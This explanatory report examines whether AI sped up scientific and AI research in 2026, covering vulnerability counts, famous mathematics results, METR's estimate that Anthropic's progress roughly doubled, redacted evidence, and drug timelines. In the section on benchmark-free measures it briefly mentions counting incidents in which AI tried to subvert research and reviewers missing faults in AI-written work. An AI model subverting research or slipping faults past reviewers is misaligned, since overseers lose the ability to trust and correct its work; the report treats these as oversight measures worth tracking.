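In the records, AI is credited with 15 of the 36 cURL flaws and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. It is credited with only 26 of 1,927 at Microsoft, but people don't always mention the tools they used, and Microsoft itself attributed the growing number of fixes to AI.

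January may be the wrong break date. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reports of the more serious flaws jumped around late March. That was when Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so they could secure their software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for the work. Ability and effort rose together, so we can't tell from the counts how much each contributed.

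METR quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found that known exploited vulnerabilities rose 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while all reported vulnerabilities rose 45%. Most of the extra flaws may not matter, but the gap could also arise because exploitation can come months or years after disclosure and because defenders may fix flaws before attackers use them. Severity ratings are a better guide to whether the extra flaws matter. Across the databases, counts of the more severe flaws rose, but less than the rest. At cURL, flaws rated above "low" rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in 2026 by late June.

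In mathematics, METR saw signs of acceleration but had trouble dating it. Thomas Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems has enough problems to give useful counts, but it records when he changed a problem's status, which may be years after someone solved it. So METR used the year of the paper that the catalogue cites. Counted this way, solutions rose in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain, and again in 2026, when many came from AI. Including 2024 in the baseline makes the 2026 rise look smaller.

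Shorter and more famous lists had too few settled problems to reliably show a change in the rate of discovery. Mathematicians had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems since 2000. They had also settled 17 of the 78 questions in computational geometry on the Open Problems Project, none of them with AI. The pace there had slowed, since 13 of the 17 were settled by 2010.

METR's third group measures how efficiently computers do something. None of its seven series showed a clear change of slope.

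| Series | Record before AI contributed | AI's part by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to train a small language model (nanoGPT) | Most of a roughly 700-fold cut since 2019 | Five contributions, a small share of the total |
| Time to train an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | 2.59 seconds | One cut of about 23% |
| Compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia (Hutter Prize) | Unchanged since October 2023 | None |
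| Speed of the Gurobi solver | 1.4-fold gain over four releases | None credited |
| Best solutions to a library of planning problems (MIPLIB) | Most improvements in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Playing strength of Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | One patch that made it 0.6% faster |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | 2.371339 | None |

METR found this puzzling because in January a research team had reported new records on all five optimization problems it tried, using a simple model and very little computing. If records were that easy to break, more of these series should have shown new ones.

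### Why some fields might speed up first

METR lists four possible explanations: people spend more on AI in some fields, some fields are harder for AI, companies keep some discoveries secret, and some fields have better data. Differences in data quality don't explain the flat series well. A volunteer plays every version of Stockfish 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine, which is about as precise as measurements of progress get, and the Stockfish series is still flat. Secrecy doesn't explain that series either, since anyone can read and improve Stockfish's code.

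Secrecy is more plausible for nanoGPT because AI companies have good reason to hide a faster way to train language models. Anthropic also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 would help with developing frontier language models, so competitors for the nanoGPT record may have got less help from it than it could have given.

The remaining explanations are spending and difficulty. A security team can ask a model to look for flaws in any program, and every flaw it finds has an obvious buyer. Few people would pay much to make Stockfish, which already beats every human, slightly stronger. But engineers have been working to improve chess programs and solvers for decades, so the remaining improvements may also be harder to find. If the problem is spending rather than difficulty, a flat series should start to move soon after someone uses a capable model on the problem it tracks.

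### The results of autumn 2026

One of the seven flat series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, moved a few weeks later. It describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, others reached 2.3755 by 1990, and the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an OpenAI system got below 2.258 in late September, reached 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October, and proved on 24 November that no method can do better.

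The drop in the exponent from 2.3713 to 2.25 would have taken about 700 years at the pace of 2010 to 2024, but about six at the pace of 1969 to 1990. Neither figure is much use for predicting future progress, because the apparent acceleration is a single jump to 2.25, and the exponent can't fall any lower.

Stephen Smale's list of 18 problems, published in 1998, makes a better test. In August METR counted five as resolved, only one of them, the Jacobian conjecture, with AI. AI then helped to settle three more:

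- In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which set off a dispute over credit.
- In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. The community behind Lean, the proof-checking program, announced "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).
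- On 24 November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under limits that can be written as straight-line inequalities.

AI helped to resolve four of Smale's problems in 2026, as many as mathematicians had resolved in the previous 27 years. At the old rate, the chance of resolving four or more in one year is about one in 50,000. AI companies target famous problems because solving one brings publicity, so a random sample of open questions might show a smaller change. But mathematicians had also been trying to solve these problems for decades.

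The famous lists of open problems don't include every advance. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who once organised two open online collaborations, each on a hard problem, learned that OpenAI had settled both on the same day. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that the sunflower conjecture, about patterns that must appear in large collections of sets, is true, and that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about how far apart two corners of a many-dimensional solid can be, is false.

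Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same theorem within hours of each other, with Anthropic first. The theorem shows that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, takes far more arithmetic than computing its close relative, the determinant. Researchers had treated the question as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s. The answer would have arrived only a few hours later without Anthropic's model, but it could easily have taken decades without any AI.

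August's cautious verdict on mathematics is therefore out of date, and the rate of discovery has clearly risen. It is less certain that the rate will stay high. The major results came within a few months, which is too short a period to distinguish a lasting increase in the rate from a one-time jump. Ten of Smale's problems also remain unsolved, and some are worded too loosely for anyone to settle. The models are solving harder problems, which is one sign that the rate is still rising. An earlier request for Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis produced only a partial result, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product, but the full proof followed the same year.

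It is safer to extend these counts only after new results have been checked. A count of announcements would have included three algebraic geometry papers that OpenAI withdrew in October after someone found a sign error. None of the three had been checked in Lean, and OpenAI itself calls its collection "raw research data".

In August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it failed on 90 others at that price, each solution cost about $20,000. That would still be cheap next to a mathematician's salary, so the number of failures matters more for judging the model's success rate than for deciding whether discovery has sped up.

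### Whether any of it makes computers faster

Several of these theorems are about speed, but they mostly haven't made computers faster, because they describe how the work grows when problems become extremely large. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, lowering the exponent to 9/4 would cut the number of steps to about a third. But the exponent leaves out a fixed multiplier, which tends to be so large in methods of this kind that nobody used the previous record-holders in real software either. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

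Other gains are tiny even before counting the multiplier. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened a proof by an Anthropic model that overturned two long-standing assumptions about the limits of algorithms. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992, which would save less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers.

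Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, also lists a faster way to multiply whole numbers. Even for numbers with as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe, the method would save less than one part in 10⁵⁴. These results matter because they show that the supposed limits could be beaten.

Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimization, takes a similar view of the Hirsch result, which bears on the simplex method. That method solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of a solid until it reaches the best one. Since some solids have corners that no short path connects, a method that only moves along the edges can't always be fast. But Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest such solid OpenAI's construction gives has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. Commercial programs also do more than follow the edges,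 using tricks such as shifting the limits of the problem slightly. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods which shift the limits are fast, so the new theorem establishes that this trick helps.

The linear programming algorithm is closer to practical use, since airlines and factories solve linear programs every day. The guarantee for earlier methods depended on how many digits the numbers in the problem have, and the guarantee for the new one does not. Because these guarantees cover the worst case, companies will switch only if a program based on the new algorithm beats their present one on ordinary problems.

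The evidence of practical gains is better where people have asked AI to solve particular problems. In November Dmitry Rybin gave GPT-6.2 Astra ten problems that had remained open through nine years of work on commercial solvers. They came from MIPLIB, another of METR's flat series. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) reports that a single agent did better than all human-designed software at finding the best solutions and proving they were the best, with an average running time of 30 minutes. Anthropic had reported similar results two weeks earlier with 300 agents.

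Rybin chose the problems himself, and someone had already published answers to a few of them elsewhere, so his test can't give a success rate for the whole library. It does help with METR's puzzle by showing that the MIPLIB series was flat at least partly because nobody had yet tried a strong enough model on its problems. The models had also improved since August, so spending may not be the full explanation. The series will change only when people submit their solutions and the library's maintainers accept them.

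Another of Rybin's tests shows that such records may not measure practical improvement. Astra was asked to optimize a mathematical score for a small image-recognition network, and it succeeded. But the network then got only about 70% of new images right, compared with 85% for one trained in the usual way.

A method that works on many problems is more useful than the answer to one. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave models only a general description of a type of problem, such as how much stock to order, how to manage queues or which products to offer, and had them write an algorithm before seeing any test cases. The algorithms from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, matched or beat the best existing methods in almost all of the tests. The problems came with every rule stated, but in a real warehouse someone has to work out the rules first. Until companies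 report lower costs, the result is evidence of capability more than of delivered progress.

### What paper counts measure

Few fields outside mathematics and computing keep lists of open problems or speed records, so people who want to measure discovery often count papers. Paper counts can mislead even in mathematics. The number of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July 2026, but people solved far too few open problems in those months to account for the increase.

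If the number of papers were growing because research had become easier, their contents should also show signs of it. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for such signs in about 70,000 papers and the records of many more. The number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but growth elsewhere had picked up only a little. Papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before. The share that linked to the code behind their results had been rising steadily, but it didn't rise faster after the release of ChatGPT.

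Researchers who had been publishing since before 2020 had their names on more papers each year. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, most of that rise disappeared. For example, if two scientists who each write one paper a year put both names on both papers, their counts double without either doing any more research.

Brand also had GPT-5.4 check 4,800 mathematical proofs for errors. If researchers were using AI to check their work before posting it, later papers should have contained fewer of the mistakes that AI can spot. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before, and some of the mistakes were in simple algebra. Brand thinks the main reason the rate didn't fall may be that researchers have been slow to adopt AI.

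His samples largely end in 2025, before the doubling in combinatorics and the autumn breakthroughs, so they don't contradict either. But they weaken the claim that language models had already sped up science broadly by then.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study and covers the decades before. It used a language model to search 41.3 million natural science papers and identified 310,957 whose authors had used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. As with coding agents, some of that gap must come from who chooses to use the tools, although it persisted when the study compared scientists with similar early careers.

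To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together, and compared how widely batches of papers spread out. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than the others, apparently because researchers who use AI concentrate on subjects with plenty of data. There was also 22% less engagement among the papers that cited the AI papers.

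The comparison shows that AI papers are more alike than other papers, which is not enough to support the study's conclusion that AI narrows science as a whole. If everyone else carried on as before, 310,957 extra papers in a few crowded subjects would not reduce the work done on other subjects. Science would narrow only if scientists had dropped other topics to write those papers. Some probably did, but these figures don't measure that.

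### Whether more production means more progress

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate, think AI could make science slower. In *Could AI slow science?*, they write that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox.

There are several kinds of evidence on the rate of discovery besides the rising research effort that Bloom and his co-authors found. Papers that change the direction of their field have become a smaller share of a growing total, so their number has stayed roughly constant. Scientists asked to compare discoveries that had won Nobel prizes rated those from recent decades about as highly as older ones. About 90% of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015.

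Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more papers can slow progress. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so when there are too many, they fall back on the well-known ones and are less likely to notice unusual ideas. Universities make this worse by rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. If AI makes papers easier to write, there will be even more of them, and good ideas will become harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

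AI can also add many mistakes to the scientific literature. Even before generative AI, errors in the use of machine learning had reportedly affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 found that none had produced a tool doctors could use.

Their measures of progress have weaknesses, several of which they point out themselves. The test for papers that change a field depends on citation habits, which have shifted over time, and it doesn't count AlphaFold as one. Nobel committees may take longer to recognise good work than they used to. A field that makes the same number of breakthroughs every year while its papers multiply also hasn't slowed down, even though each paper contributes less on average. There is strong evidence that paper counts are a bad measure of progress, but much weaker evidence that extra papers slow it down.

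Brand's figures suggest that AI had not caused a flood of papers in most fields by 2025, though the rise in combinatorics may be the start of one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help readers cope by finding errors and picking out the papers worth reading, provided that journals and funders reward people for such work.

Mathematics in 2026 is the hardest case for their argument. Besides adding papers, AI answered questions that mathematicians had agreed were important long before anyone could have chosen them to make AI look good. Lean checked many of the proofs, so human readers didn't have to. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so an equally large increase in papers could do more damage there.

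Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an answer is not the same as understanding. Their own example is the Earth-centred model of the solar system, which predicted the planets' movements well but was wrong about how they move. A 250,000-page proof would settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also hoped a proof would explain why the primes behave as they do, and no one could read one that long.

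In the matrix case, by contrast, mathematicians came to understand the new method well enough to build on it. OpenAI's October proof showed that a method with exponent 9/4 exists but didn't construct one. Before the end of the month, Pass (2026) had constructed one with more elementary tools in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and had developed a general technique for combining multiplications. Other mathematicians extended the bound to further number systems and worked out why that kind of argument couldn't lower it further.

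## AI research as the nearest thing to a direct test

Outside mathematics, a speed-up should appear first in the development of AI itself. Almost all the work happens on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. They can think of a change to a model, write the code, train a small version and compare it with the old one, often within days. They also use AI more heavily than almost anyone else. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code added to the company's own programs. By May 2026 the share had passed 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If AI had not sped up research under these conditions, it would be hard to believe that it was about to do so in biology.

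The results are hard to interpret, however, because AI research produces capability. In medicine, a capable AI can help produce a working drug, but in AI research it helps produce a more capable model, which people judge by its test scores. Someone who doubts that high scores lead to new technology has no reason to change her mind if scores start rising twice as fast. The scores can still show whether AI has sped up one kind of research.

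### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to answer it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. The data covered benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased ones, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on the company's own scores for them.

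METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The main published evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index is needed because single benchmarks become saturated too quickly to show a trend. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each one follows this curve:

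score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each model has one C across all benchmarks and each benchmark has one D across all models, so a computer can search for the values that best fit the whole table of scores. This puts models from 2024 and 2026 on one scale even if they have few benchmarks in common.

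A point on the scale means little by itself, but METR could compare how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025. The ratio of the two rates is a compression factor.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
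| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two. The second row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval, and its lower end would mean almost no change in pace. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the later rise was smaller than it looks. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and leave 1.9 closer to the truth.

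The index also becomes less precise when models score near the maximum on its benchmarks. On the curve above, going from 95% to 99% takes as large a rise in capability as going from 50% to 84%. A few faulty questions can therefore greatly change a strong model's estimated capability. METR warns that scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching the maximum.

The dates matter as much as the scores. METR could date each model from the day most Anthropic employees got access, which may be well before any public release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April and otherwise no change of pace. Including the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend.

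Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line Anthropic had fitted to its earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the jump was equal to about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above the line. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year would bring about 26 points instead of 14, and a jump the size of Mythos Preview's would supply nearly half of the extra 12. The case for a lasting change in slope therefore depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. The public records for training small models, which had barely moved by August, would not have revealed such a change either.

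### Separating AI from compute and other causes

A company can improve its models faster by buying more hardware, and that would not be evidence that AI speeds up research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If compute grows at the same rate as before, it adds about as many points a year as before, so it can't explain the acceleration. The extra improvement must then come from better algorithms, data and training methods.

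*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) gives some support for this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years. The company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best available at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders have usually overestimated this figure, so anyone who used their guesses to explain Anthropic's progress overestimated hardware's contribution. But algorithms already had this role when people were finding them without much help from AI, so Kaplan's statement doesn't show how much of the recent gain is due to AI.

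Gains from compute and gains from algorithms are also hard to separate, because some methods work much better in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. If a company finds the design and then buys more hardware, much of the gain will look like algorithmic progress even though it depended on the extra hardware. Davidson thinks the error is small if companies compare methods every few months, as he guesses they do, and he asks them to publish the data.

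A bigger worry is reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies at first spent very little on it. If it took up 1% of a company's training compute, the company could do ten times as much of it while raising the total by only 9%. The resulting burst of progress would not show up as faster growth in total compute, and it would end once reinforcement learning took up a large share of that compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR updated its measurements in early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is the same rate, so on that measure growth had neither slowed nor sped up during 2026.

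AI progress has also doubled its pace before without AI's help. Epoch AI found that the best models' progress on its index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused the increase, so a new way of training can evidently double the pace on many tests, at least for a while. One of the four measures Epoch examined, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

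METR accepts part of this argument and thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life". If the 80% estimate is right, most of AI's contribution therefore comes from working alongside people.

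If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI its pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

### What the redactions leave unchecked

Outsiders can check parts of the 1.9 against public models, but they can do much less to check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need this material to tell whether the gain is a lasting one from AI or a temporary one from reinforcement learning.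 METR did see figures for the compute used in each kind of training, so it may have been able to rule out a temporary gain from reinforcement learning, but readers have to trust METR on that.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. It may be, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. An outsider should probably treat the 80% as the opinion of well-informed people who have a good record but can only partly explain their reasoning.

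Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors, which is believable. Its other interests conflicted. Fast progress would please investors shortly before the share offering, but Amodei had called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had a smaller conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also says that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

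### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Three months earlier, Anthropic had given a lower figure in its public August risk report, which said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

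According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. No measurement in this field can distinguish 1.97 times that pace from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already met it.

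The estimates disagree partly because they use different baselines. The August statement, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes it, compares the speed of research at Anthropic with what it would be without AI, while METR's headline figure compares it with past speed. If research has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, research is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI and twice as fast as before, so "not yet 2" and "about twice as fast" can both be true.

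Anthropic's evidence had also been getting weaker as its models got stronger. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff because of the survey's size and wording, and because people are known to have difficulty judging their own speed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) observes that by August the company still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

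### What a doubling implies about the researchers

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argues in three steps that a doubling of overall progress means AI must be speeding up the researchers much more than twofold.

1. Capability grows through both compute and better methods. If each used to supply half the growth and only methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
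2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute does not change, progress rises with the square root of the work. Researchers must then be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is therefore a factor of 10.

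Anthropic's staff informally put the factor at about 12. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but people have previously overestimated how much AI speeds them up, and METR had given little weight to Anthropic's earlier staff survey.

Greenblatt's rule of thumb (a power of 0.55) gives a much smaller number. Researchers would need to be only about 2.5 times as productive to account for the factor of 1.7 that AI contributes, which happens to match Kwa's (2026) best guess from the company's code output. The larger and smaller estimates differ mainly in how much compute is assumed to limit researchers, and Anthropic redacted details about bottlenecks that might settle this.

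Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt himself had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. The top of that range is just within what METR says would not surprise it, but METR's central estimate is far higher. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. He thinks anyone who changed their mind a great deal in November had misjudged what was already public.

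If better models keep speeding up work on the next ones, progress could continue to accelerate. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, were among those who revised their forecasts in response to METR.

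Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), published three weeks after METR's report, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Someone can accept that progress at Anthropic doubled and still side with Erdil, because one doubling over one year doesn't show whether the next will come sooner or at all. Cotra's third step gives a reason to doubt that it will, since AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the pace.

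### Measures that do not depend on benchmarks

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has. Chan and colleagues argue that benchmarks are poor evidence of this because real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and requires people to coordinate. Nine of their measures use surveys, work records or company accounts instead of tests. Six of those nine are listed here, each with another possible cause of the same result, because none would be conclusive alone.

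| Measure | Sign that AI is doing more of the research | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time, logged by software | Hours move from coding to checking and planning | Managers reorganise the work |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Fewer people, or a widening gap between them | Budget cuts, or competition for a few stars |
| How the company divides its compute | More goes to running models inside the company | Staff use AI for tasks of little value |
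| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
| AI's part in major decisions, from a survey | AI helps choose research plans and training runs | Staff misjudge how much it influenced them |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | The list gets longer | The company accepts more risk |

The other three are a survey of staff about their productivity, a count of faults that people later find in AI's work, and a count of incidents in which AI tried to subvert the research. The last two are about oversight. If a company's models write more of the code while reviewers miss more of the faults, the company may be quickly producing work that it will later have to correct.

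These measures would help most in working out what caused a change in progress. If progress doubled while researchers' hours, the division of compute and the list of permitted actions stayed the same, AI would be an unlikely cause. METR looked at some such data, including staff numbers and AI use. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect several of the measures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals, which could reveal a good deal without giving one company's methods to another.

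The 14 measures would not remove the circularity, because most of them track how much AI takes part in the research rather than how much progress results. Only the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance tracks progress directly, and somebody has to define that level with a test.

A possible substitute is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's figures in November, and Kaplan followed with Anthropic's. Measuring loss doesn't require a set of exam questions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is better than raw compute for pacing development, since gains in compute efficiency seem to be a large part of the acceleration. Because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement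 learning, it might also help show how much recent progress came from that stage. But loss, like a benchmark score, measures what a model can do, not whether it has led to new technology such as a medicine.

### How far the doubling carries over

The doubling removes one objection to larger claims. If Anthropic's heavy use of its own models had produced no speed-up, a tenfold speed-up in biology would have looked very unlikely. The doubling is also a rough upper limit on how much general-purpose AI could have been speeding up laboratory sciences by October 2026, because researchers in those fields have to wait for physical experiments and few of them use AI as intensively. Later models could exceed that limit.

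Cotra's arithmetic is less encouraging for other fields than her conclusion about AI. In her model, researchers who work about ten times as fast only double overall progress, largely because the compute for experiments does not speed up with them. Experiments on cells and animals limit progress in biology in the same way. If thinking and experiments mattered equally, and the number of experiments stayed the same, the square-root rule would require 100 times as much thinking for a tenfold speed-up. Amodei's powerful AI could supply that. But the rule assumes an elasticity of 1, and at one half, the figure Jones uses, even unlimited thinking would only double the pace.

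The doubling more directly supports an earlier start to Amodei's 5 to 10 years. If powerful AI was four years away at the earlier pace, it is two years away at the new one, provided the new pace lasts and the tests measure the abilities that matter.

In February, *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposed a separate measure of what happens after that. Cotra imagines that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. She suspects that many people who aren't especially worried about AI expect it to reach human level soon but to change the physical world slowly. METR's result gives them a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but their answer to Cotra's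 question could stay the same, whether it was barely above one, two or ten.

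## Medicine and materials, where results must pass through the physical world

Nobody can yet answer Cotra's question for spacecraft or batteries. Drug development is easier to check, because companies register their trials and regulators publish what they approve. In materials science, other scientists have had time to examine two well-known announcements from 2023.

### From a target to an approval

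A drug project usually starts with a target, such as the protein in the kidney example, and a search for a molecule that acts on it. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of AI-designed drugs and their failures, puts the usual time from target to first human trial at three to six years. Phase I then tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II tests for a benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.

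Clinical trials are the longest stage of drug development. The trade group BIO (2021) found that drugs take 10.5 years on average to get from Phase I to approval. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers, reports a median of 10 years for 2025 in *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). A drug entering Phase I now has a lower chance of approval than the usual "one in ten". BIO put the chance at 7.9% for 2011 to 2020, and Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) put it at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023.

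Suppose a company chose a new target in January 2026. The table shows when a typical drug from that project would reach patients, depending on which steps AI speeds up.

| What AI speeds up | Target to first trial | First trial to approval | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 to 6 years | 10 years | 2039 to 2042 |
| Discovery, to the 12 to 18 months that companies report | 1 to 1.5 years | 10 years | 2037 |
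| Discovery, which becomes instant | None | 10 years | 2036 |
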